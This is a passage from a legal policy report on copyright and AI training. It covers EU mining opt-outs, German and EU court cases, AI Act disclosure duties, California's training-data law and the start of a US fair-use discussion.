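Parliament could avoid the argument over section 27 by passing a market-access rule, which a model must meet to be offered in a country, wherever it was trained. The consultation raised the idea as part of option 1, the plan to strengthen copyright, but did not propose a specific rule. Some rights holders wanted the rule in copyright law, but many preferred a separate regulatory duty like those in the EU's AI Act.

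The best argument for such a rule is that similar products should compete on equal terms. The example developer needs licences for almost everything it copies in London. An American rival can copy the same British writing in California without needing a licence under UK law, then sell its model to the same London customers. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the High Court's ruling may discourage companies from training in the UK.

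Rights holders expected a market-access rule to increase licensing, because developers building models for Britain would no longer be able to rely on foreign copyright exceptions. The Publishers Association told the UK government that offering a model in Britain already infringed copyright if the developer had trained it abroad on protected content. The High Court later rejected that interpretation for models that contain no copies of that content.

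Technology companies warned that new restrictions could leave Britain with fewer models. The IP Federation, which represents companies that rely on intellectual property, agreed that equal terms were desirable but wanted to achieve them by making Britain a better place to develop AI. That approach and a market-access rule would both reduce the difference between the London developer in the example and its American rival, but the rule would do so by raising the rival's costs, without making the London company's licences cheaper.

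The UK government shared the fear that providers would withdraw or delay their models, and added that they might remove features. It thought others might seek licences for training they had already done. The warning is plausible, but the government called the effects uncertain and did not estimate how likely a withdrawal was.

Whether providers would withdraw from Britain would depend largely on what the rule required. A provider that needed a British licence for every work in a finished model would have to trace the owners of billions of items or train a new model, and might realistically withdraw instead. A duty to publish a summary of sources and follow a copyright policy would be far easier to meet, especially for companies that already do both for the EU. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a strong objection to applying British copyright law in full to foreign training, but a weaker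 one to a limited duty of disclosure.

In March 2026 the UK government left the question of imported models to the courts and waited for the law abroad to settle. It noted that developers abroad were already licensing more content, including British content, which might reduce the difference between countries without any new British law. It planned to keep the question under review and seek closer international alignment, including through the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for intellectual property.

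Waiting for the appeal was reasonable, because ministers could hardly design a new rule without knowing what the existing one meant. But judges can only interpret the words "infringing copy", whereas Parliament could exempt small companies, allow time for licensing or replace a ban with a fee. If Getty wins, Britain may end up with something close to a market-access rule for downloadable models, without any of those adjustments. Ministers would then face the risk that made them hesitate in March, that developers would withdraw their models from Britain.

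### If the example developer trains abroad

If the London company rents computers overseas and uses them to collect the 10 million web pages, download the 50,000 pirated books and train its model, UK law does not cover that copying. It does cover the 20,000 scans the company made in London, and sending those files abroad would not undo the infringement. To avoid it, the company would have had to ship the printed books overseas and scan them there.

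If the company then transfers the finished weights to a server in London, it imports them for business. Under the High Court's ruling, this is not secondary infringement as long as the model contains no copies of protected works. A popular novel may appear many times in the company's training collection, so the company would be wise to remove duplicates before training and test whether the model can reproduce passages. If the model has memorised a novel, the copyright owner could sue over both the weights and the new copy on the London server.

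A victory for Getty would be much worse for the company that trained the model. The company chose the training data itself, knows that it has no licences and could not have relied on a British exception. The owners of the books and web pages would have a strong argument that the weights were an infringing copy and that the company had reason to believe they were. The company could probably avoid secondary infringement by keeping the weights on the foreign server and selling British customers access over the internet.

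Even then, the company could be liable if the model reproduced a substantial part of someone's book for a customer in Britain. The company would also need licences for any protected material it copied in London to fine-tune the model.

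## How does the EU opt-out for text and data mining work?

A British company that wants to train its model abroad could do so in the EU, which adopted an exception for commercial data mining in 2019. The British government based its abandoned plan on this exception. The rules are in Articles 3 and 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Member states had to write the directive into their own laws by June 2021. Germany did so in sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act, which its courts have applied in the main cases so far. Britain had left the EU by then and never adopted either article.

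### The two exceptions

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including commercial ones |
| Access | The miner must have lawful access | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Keeping copies | Allowed for research, including checking results, in secure storage | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |
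| Opt-out | None | Rights holders may opt out |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| Computer programs | Not covered | Covered |

Whether Article 3 applies depends on what kind of organisation does the mining. A research organisation must exist mainly to do research, or to teach and do research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The British research exception depends on the purpose of the mining, so a company could use it for a non-commercial project. The EU rule does, however, let a university mine in partnership with a business and use the business's software. The EU's legislators expected any harm to rights holders to be minimal and told member states not to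 compensate them.

Article 4 applies to everyone else. It covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explained. The developer may store its dataset, which solves the London company's problem with Britain's exception for temporary copies. But the directive sets no time limit in months or years. A developer that trains a new model every year could argue that it always needs the dataset, while a rights holder could answer that the need ended with the first model.

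Both articles permit copying and extracting data from databases, but not publishing the results. *LAION vs Kneschke*, by the digital policy think tank Open Future, notes that a few countries, including Slovenia and Bulgaria, also let researchers make their mining results available. Elsewhere, a developer needs another legal basis to distribute a dataset that contains protected works.

Article 4 helps AI developers only if training counts as text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". A language model learns correlations between tokens, so training fits this definition fairly well. Critics argue that the legislators of 2019 were thinking of software that analyses texts, not software that writes competing ones, and that mining is at most one part of training. Bonadio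 (2026) concluded in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that Article 4 authorises any temporary copies made in training unless a rights holder has validly opted out.

In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who independently advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a similar view in the Hungarian case Like Company v Google. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also covers what lawful access means for a developer. The directive treats freely available web pages as lawfully accessible, which leaves open how to treat pirate sites that are free to visit. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar wrote that developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get around technical protection. A short story pasted into an ordinary forum without permission is a harder case, because nothing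 about the site would indicate the infringement.

### Do plain-language terms count?

How a rights holder opts out depends on whether the work is publicly available online. For a printed book, a contract or a simple declaration can be enough. In 2024, Penguin Random House began printing a notice on its copyright pages that reserves its books from the Article 4 exception. For content that is publicly available online, the rights holder has to use machine-readable means. The directive's introductory text gives "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" as examples.

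That example caused years of argument because website terms are usually prose written for people. A crawler in 2019 could download them but could not reliably detect that a paragraph about acceptable use also forbade data mining.

Kneschke v LAION became the main test of the problem. LAION is a German non-profit association that published a dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and text, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. To build it, LAION downloaded pictures and used software to check that each one matched its description, but it published only links to them. One of the pictures, by the photographer Robert Kneschke, came from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms, written in plain English, prohibited automated downloading.

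The Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It applied the German version of Article 3, which has no opt-out, so the agency's terms could not help him. TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court* explains that LAION had released the dataset free of charge and that nobody had presented evidence of a commercial body controlling it. The judges added that the agency's terms would probably have been a valid opt-out if LAION had needed Article 4. This remark did not affect the result, but it was bad news for businesses. Open Future concluded that Kneschke had sued the wrong organisation and would have had a better chance against Stability AI or another company that trained on the dataset for profit.

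Kneschke lost again at Hamburg's Higher Regional Court on 10 December 2025, on grounds much more useful to commercial developers. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the court applied Article 4 as well as Article 3, and held that a reservation in natural language was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The case concerned the making of a dataset, not the training of a model, despite the law firm's title. heise online's *AI Training* reported that the court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

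Courts elsewhere have disagreed too. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, but it required no particular format. In October 2025 a Danish court held that a scraping ban stated on an ordinary web page could be enough. *LAION Round 2*, a Kluwer Copyright Blog post comparing these rulings, notes that neither concerned AI training.

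Szpunar's approach could reconcile most of these decisions. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepted that website terms may be sufficient if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The Hamburg appeal court could then have been right that the website's wording was not a valid opt-out in 2021, while the same wording could still be valid in 2026. A company that sells a chatbot for reviewing contracts, for example, would struggle to convince a judge that its crawler cannot interpret a written ban on data mining.

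But reading the terms of several million websites takes far more work than checking a short file on each, and many terms are vague. For example, it is unclear whether "for personal use only" is the express reservation that Article 4 requires. The second part of *LAION Round 2* argues that opt-outs in different formats will work at scale only if they share a common vocabulary. Without one, a crawler might process a notice correctly but still be unable to determine which uses the owner wanted to stop.

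### Does the opt-out follow the work?

Robots.txt, the file most websites use to give crawlers instructions, covers only the site it is on. A novelist can edit the file on her own site but not on a fan's site that has copied her first chapter. Article 4 refers to works whose use "their rightholders" have reserved, which suggests that her opt-out should apply to every copy of the chapter, but a crawler visiting the fan's site finds no sign of it. She could put the opt-out in the metadata of the chapter's file, so that it is copied with the file, but many websites remove metadata when somebody uploads a picture or document.

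Website operators often do not own what is on their sites, so an opt-out may be written by someone other than the copyright owner. Kneschke, for example, relied on terms that his agency had written. According to the intellectual property firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), the appeal court accepted that an agency's opt-out can in principle protect the photographer, and rejected this one only because of its form. Accepting agency opt-outs is sensible for photographers who sell through agencies, but it does not help the novelist, since the fan has no reason to opt out on her behalf.

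Another drawback of robots.txt is that a site using it to block all crawlers may disappear from search engines. Google therefore lets websites use a separate label, Google-Extended, to refuse AI training while staying in its search results. Szpunar named both robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to opt out. The owner of a small website still has to know which label each developer uses. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a joint robots.txt signal against training, which would leave owners with fewer labels to track. The signal would not cover chatbots that fetch pages to answer a question.

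### What if the opt-out comes too late?

The directive has no specific rule for a rights holder who opts out after a developer has copied the work. The most natural reading is that the opt-out applies only to later copying, because the developer made its copy lawfully and may keep it for as long as mining requires. The Hamburg appeal court also judged the agency's terms by the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy, although it did not have to rule on a late opt-out.

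It is less clear whether a developer may use a stored dataset to train its next model after a rights holder opts out. Training again usually makes further copies, and the rights holder could argue that each copy needs to fall under the exception when the developer makes it. The developer would answer that permission to keep a work for mining means little if it may no longer mine it. The directive supports both arguments to some degree. In either case, a late opt-out has little effect on a finished model. Developers cannot simply delete one author's influence from the weights, and if the model has not memorised her work, it may contain no copy for her to object to.

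The opt-out is weaker for anyone who published online before hearing of it, because much of the web was already in AI datasets by the time authors began opting out.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

Respecting opt-outs does not make a trained model lawful if it can reproduce a work it learned from. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos". ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to produce.

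The Regional Court in Munich ruled mostly in GEMA's favour in November 2025. It reasoned that if simple prompts could reproduce the lyrics, they must be fixed in the model's weights, and that fixing them there was a form of copying. It accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse its training data. But it held that the exception did not cover lyrics memorised in the model, because they remain after the analysis and contribute nothing to it. The court also found that the lyrics in the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible for them because it had trained and run the model.

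The judgment was open to appeal, and it helps only the owners of works that a model can reproduce. But it also requires developers to check what a model retains, even when every work in the dataset was free to use, and no opt-out system can satisfy that requirement.

### Like Company v Google

Like Company is a Hungarian publisher whose free news sites earn money from advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, along with complaints from critics, none of which was in the article.

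Like Company sued Google in Budapest for infringing its press publishers' right, which is separate from copyright and covers the online use of news publications. It said Google had trained on its articles and reproduced them in its chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The case was the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice.

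Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. He wrote that they were hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and because training is not an online use of a press publication. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already argued that the dispute was about using a model rather than training one. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the court to be cautious.

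Szpunar nevertheless addressed the training questions in case the judges wanted help with them. He concluded that training on works involves copying them, and that Article 4 generally permits those copies. He also examined each part of the three-step test and found no reason to read the exception more narrowly. His reasoning is a serious answer to the British Copyright Council's objection that even an exception with an opt-out would fail the test. But he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

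On the chatbot's answers he was less favourable to Google. A publisher has no monopoly over the facts in a story. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he proposed that a chatbot may infringe the publisher's right of reproduction in two situations:

- it reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping;
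- its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

If such answers appear systematically, the provider may also infringe the publisher's right to make the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if this use is part of its business model or it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that a publisher implicitly agrees to such use by putting articles online for free. But he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

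An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow it. They began deliberating in November 2026 and had not given judgment by early December. If they accept his advice, they will rule on the chatbot's answers and leave the questions about training undecided. That would disappoint the British government, which in March gave as one of its reasons to wait that this court had not settled the law. Kneschke's appeal might then be the next chance to settle it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, as a court of last resort, generally has to refer an unclear question of EU law to Luxembourg, and a reference can easily take more than a year.

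### Proposals to change Article 4

In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and for fair payment to rights holders. It also wanted developers to identify the works they had used. If a developer did not, Parliament wanted courts to presume that it had used a claimant's work unless it could prove otherwise. The resolution also proposed a role for the EU's intellectual property office in managing opt-outs, which could help people whose work appears on websites they do not control.

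The resolution changed no law. Only the European Commission can formally propose amending the directive, and Article 30 requires it to review the directive, starting no earlier than 7 June 2026. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of machine-readable opt-out formats that developers of general-purpose models should respect. An agreed list would reduce the arguments over website terms without amending the directive, but it could not by itself settle what counts as a valid opt-out under Article 4.

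*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, defends the existing system and opposes both compulsory licences for each work and a presumption of use. Biga concedes that easier access to data leaves less for its owners, but argues that copyright can still protect them when a model's output copies their work. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that recites lyrics, but such protection is less help to an illustrator who loses commissions to a model that learned from her pictures but never reproduces one. Like many rights holders, Biga wants standardised, machine-readable opt-outs with clear rules on when they are valid.

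### What Britain copied

Option 3 in the British consultation closely resembled Article 4, including its lawful-access condition and machine-readable opt-out. The government knew that Europeans disagreed about how the opt-out worked and hoped to avoid the same disputes by standardising the formats as far as possible. It noted that robots.txt applies to whole sites and gives little control over individual works, and asked whether the state should help to enforce compliance. The package also included greater openness about training, whereas the EU added its disclosure duties later, in the AI Act.

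This was mainly a promise to find better tools, because the consultation contained no finished standard. Britain never drafted the statute, but doing so would have given it one advantage. It could have settled how to treat website terms or late opt-outs from the start, while the EU has to rely on judges or amend its directive.

### If the example developer moves to the EU

Suppose the 15-person company rents computers in Dublin and repeats all its collecting and training there. Under Article 4, it would need a licence to use the 3 million web pages with a machine-readable refusal or the 50,000 pirated books, but it could use most of the other 7 million pages without asking anyone.

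A company that builds language models should not assume that it may use all 7 million websites. Some will forbid mining in their written terms, and the company will be expected to read those terms if the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test. A cautious company would use software to check each site's terms, exclude sites that forbid mining, and keep a dated record of every site's terms and robots.txt file at the time of the crawl.

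For the 20,000 printed books, the company would have to check whether the rights holder has reserved the right to mine them, which can be done in a notice on the copyright page or a declaration by the publisher. It may scan any book it has bought that has no such reservation, but it would have to scan the books again in Dublin. At best, it could train on about 7.02 million of its 10.07 million works, compared with the small number it can use in Britain without a licence.

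A partnership with an Irish university might allow the 3 million refused pages to be mined, because rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3. The university would have to do the mining for scientific research, and the company could not use decisive influence over the university to get preferential access to the results. If the company then copied the same pages for its own commercial model, Article 4 would govern that copying and the refusals would apply.

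## What must developers disclose about training data?

An author who opts out of data mining in the EU cannot see whether developers respect her choice, because they keep their training datasets private. The EU addressed this problem in its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI mainly according to how risky its uses are. Article 53(1) of the Act puts two copyright duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the company must:

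- adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs from the mining exception;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape some of the Act's other paperwork, but not these two duties.

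Neither duty changes who needs a licence, and whether a developer publishes a summary does not determine whether its training infringed copyright. Under Recital 108 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office monitors compliance with both duties but does not check work by work what a company copied. An author who believes a developer used her book has to bring her own copyright claim.

### When the duties apply

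The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they offered before the duties began. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand access to a model or restrict its availability on the market. However, in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the office to deal first with priorities such as safety and security.

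The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). The two copyright duties did not change. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks every amendment, shows none in either duty. Industry had asked for more time, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, but legislators kept the August 2026 date.

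### The code of practice

The Commission's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, adds detail that Article 53 leaves out about what a good copyright policy contains. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The law firm Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) recommends the code as a practical guide to compliance.

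In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to:

1. write a copyright policy, apply it and keep it up to date;
2. copy only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web, without getting around paywalls, and exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers;
3. obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable opt-outs;
4. take steps to prevent their models from producing infringing output;
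5. give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

The second and third commitments cover crawling by the company or on its behalf. They do little about datasets that others have already compiled, such as a collection of pirated books.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not take on the copyright commitments. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act still binds both Meta and xAI.

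### Does the policy cover training outside the EU?

Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that offers a model in the EU should follow the copyright policy duty wherever it trained the model, so that no provider gains an advantage by applying lower standards abroad. This would make the duty the kind of market-access rule that some British rights holders want.

A recital, as part of a law's introduction, helps judges interpret the articles but cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the policy's reach as unsettled.

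A developer could argue that Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that this law does not govern copies made in California, so a policy for training there would have nothing to comply with. The Commission could reply that Article 53 applies to everyone who offers a model in the EU and mentions opt-outs specifically. If the duty covered only training inside the EU, it would miss most of the models that legislators were worried about. The Commission's argument seems stronger, because the recital supports a plausible reading of an unclear article without contradicting its wording. But no court had decided the point by early December 2026.

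The dispute matters less for web crawling than for printed books, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt usually does so everywhere. Suppose a developer in California buys and scans a novel that carries a notice reserving it from the EU exception. If American courts treat the scanning as fair use, the developer needs no licence there, but its EU policy might still require it to leave the novel out. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government told a New York court that AI training was fair use and a matter of national security. Constantin argued that the EU had drafted Recital 106 to prevent exactly that.

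Even if the recital has full effect, the AI Office can fine the developer, but the novelist cannot use the recital to sue for copying that took place in California. The duty to publish a summary applies whichever country's copyright law governed the training, because it requires the developer to disclose facts about a model.

### What goes into the summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the mandatory form. After naming the company, the model and any earlier model that it modified, the company fills in these fields:

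| Field | What the company must disclose | What a rights holder still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Size and type of data | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video; languages; types of content; latest collection date | How much of the text came from novels or newspapers |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
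| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences, and for what kinds of content | Who granted the licences, and for how much |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a description | The names of datasets that are not public |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Which pages it copied, and the names of most small sites |
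| User data | Which of its services supplied data, and in what form | Whether it used a particular person's messages |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | Which works those models learned from, unless their own summaries help |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned | The titles |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | The measures it took | Whether they worked for a particular book or picture |

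The size ranges are very broad. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for choosing such ranges over the precise figures it had proposed.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data that the company used for one type of content. If the company took 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 300 billion. At roughly 100,000 tokens a book, it could leave a collection of 3 million books unnamed, while the pirated collection Books3 had fewer than 200,000.

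The list of domains should be the most useful part, because a newspaper can look for its own address. But the list covers only the top 10% of domains, which will seldom include a novelist's personal website. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer owners who ask about an unlisted domain. The list also covers only crawling by the company or on its behalf. A company that uses Common Crawl's archive instead must name and link to the archive but does not have to list the websites in it. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope when the template came out.

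The Commission asks for little detail about licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders involved already know about the deal. A publisher that signs a deal knows about it, but an author may not know what her publisher has licensed.

The London company from the earlier examples might not have to fill in the form. Commission guidelines generally treat a text model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The company's 10 million web pages and 70,000 books might contain 17 billion tokens, and a firm of 15 people is unlikely to reach the threshold with so little text.

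If its model did qualify, the company would list 1,000 domains, because small firms may list 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The 50,000 books it copied from a pirate site might make up a third of everything it took from the internet, so that site would probably be first on the list, and a novelist could search the site for her own title. An accurate summary would come close to an admission of infringement, which gives the company a strong reason to be vague. The 20,000 scanned books would appear only as a general description.

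### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in the EU, shows what a large developer discloses. OpenAI ticked the highest range for all four types of content, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, and it did not say which of the archive's many versions it used. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, it ticked neither yes nor no, but added a box marked "Other" and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships, some of which include access to private archives.

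For the domain list, OpenAI gave categories, such as research repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, so newspapers, libraries and authors could not check whether their own websites were included. It did name its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which crawler to block. OpenAI said GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt, and that it also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets where they are available.

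The companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not used the template for their new models that year. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

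The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points and graded it separately for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a model from Switzerland's national AI initiative, got an A and an A+. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered one question about its data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Two of the study's three authors work at the lab. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later showed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the small developer Pleias had an A+ for both.

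The researchers chose their own weights and counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a company could get a low grade without having broken the law. Outsiders may also learn little from a summary with a high grade. The image company Bria, for example, scored well partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the form requires little. The missing domain lists are more serious, since the template expressly requires them. The tracker cites press reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty.

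Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for wider effects of the AI Act on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They found just over 1,500 mentions of the Act in more than 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible for it rather than how to achieve it. There is little sign that the Act has changed how most developers document their work, though the low number does not show widespread non-compliance, because many projects on the site are too small for the copyright duties to apply.

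### California's disclosure law

California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California must post documentation online about its training data. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, wherever the developer trained them. Small companies are not exempt, so the London firm would have to publish a summary if it sold its chatbot to Californians.

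California's law lists 12 topics that developers must cover. Those of most interest to creators are the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyright material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Unlike the EU, California has no standard form and does not require a list of domains or a copyright policy. Disclosing whether a dataset contains copyright material is also of limited use, because almost any large collection of web pages contains some.

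The first disclosures under California's law were general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" and gave no details of particular datasets. Comparing these disclosures with European ones can still be useful. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's California disclosure says it began collecting data around 2018, while its EU summary gives a crawling period that starts in about March 2013, before the company existed. The dates may refer to different things, such as OpenAI's own collection and data that others gathered earlier, but neither document explains the difference.

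xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. As Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It also argued that California was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's training-data disclosure law. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than political speech. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data before relying on its medical answers. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning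 but had not shown that it was likely to. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

A federal appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. California's law remains in force. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. California defends the law as a way to inform consumers, so a win would not necessarily allow the state to require a detailed list of works for the benefit of copyright owners.

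### Should developers have to disclose more?

Creators argue that they can neither sue nor sell licences without better disclosure. An author who sues over training has to show that the developer copied her book, which is hard because a model trained on it may never reproduce a sentence from it. A court can order the developer to hand over records, but only after she has found enough evidence and money to start a case. She also has little bargaining power over a licence if the developer knows that she cannot prove copying. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, makes a broader case in its brief against xAI, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that large technology companies control what the public can find out about these systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly on information.

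The argument about evidence is convincing, but disclosure helps only people who have a claim, and American law determines whether they have one when the training took place in California. It is also uncertain whether disclosure leads to more licences. The European summaries provide no test of this yet, because most are too vague for a rights holder to use in a negotiation.

Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. In its appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI. California's lawyers answered that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Secrecy matters most for private archives and for how a company filters and mixes its data, and the EU template protects much of that information. A rival would probably gain less from learning that a company had crawled a well-known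 newspaper.

The other objection is that nobody could list every work, because a training collection may contain billions of items, many with several owners, and no complete register of owners exists. This is a strong argument against a list of works and owners, but a much weaker one against a list of domains, since a crawler needs the address of every page it visits and the developer can record it. A company could also let owners search for their own domains, much as the Commission recommends, which would reveal less to rivals than publishing the whole list. A domain search would not find pirated copies on other people's sites, so the company would have to search the text itself to find those.

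Disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits, but one of the EU duty's stated purposes is to help rights holders enforce their rights.

Britain has so far chosen voluntary best practice, although ministers have not ruled out a legal duty to disclose. Respondents to the UK government's consultation were divided over whether to follow the EU's rules.

British creators can already read the EU summaries, which cover many of the models they worry about. A British code that only repeated the EU template would add little, except for models not on sale in the EU. It could be more useful if it required the exact version of each dataset, a full list of domains and a way for owners to search for their work. But the EU's experience suggests that companies would not disclose this voluntarily. The largest developers had published no summaries five months after the duty began, and many more summaries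 appeared around the time fines became possible, though some of that increase reflects new models and a more thorough search. In September, OpenAI still gave no list of domains, although the law required one and the AI Office could already fine it.

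## Does fair use in the United States allow AI training?

AI developers in the United States rely on fair use, which judges may not apply until years after the copying, whereas developers in the EU can often check before copying a web page whether the EU exception covers it. In June 2025 two federal judges ruled that training a chatbot on books was fair use, but in September 2026 an appeals court ruled that training a legal search engine on a competitor's material was not.

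### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four fair use factors that a court must weigh together. The developer has to prove the defence.

| Factor | Developer's argument | Rights holder's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial | Training extracts patterns from a book, whereas readers buy it to read | The developer sells a product that can do the same job as the work, such as reporting the news |
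| Nature of the work | Much of the web is factual and already published | Copyright protects novels, songs and pictures most strongly |
| Amount used | A model needs whole works to learn from, and users see little or none of them | The developer copied every word |
| Effect on the market for the work, or on its value | A chatbot's answers do not replace any particular book | The output competes with the work, and unpaid copying destroys the market for training licences |

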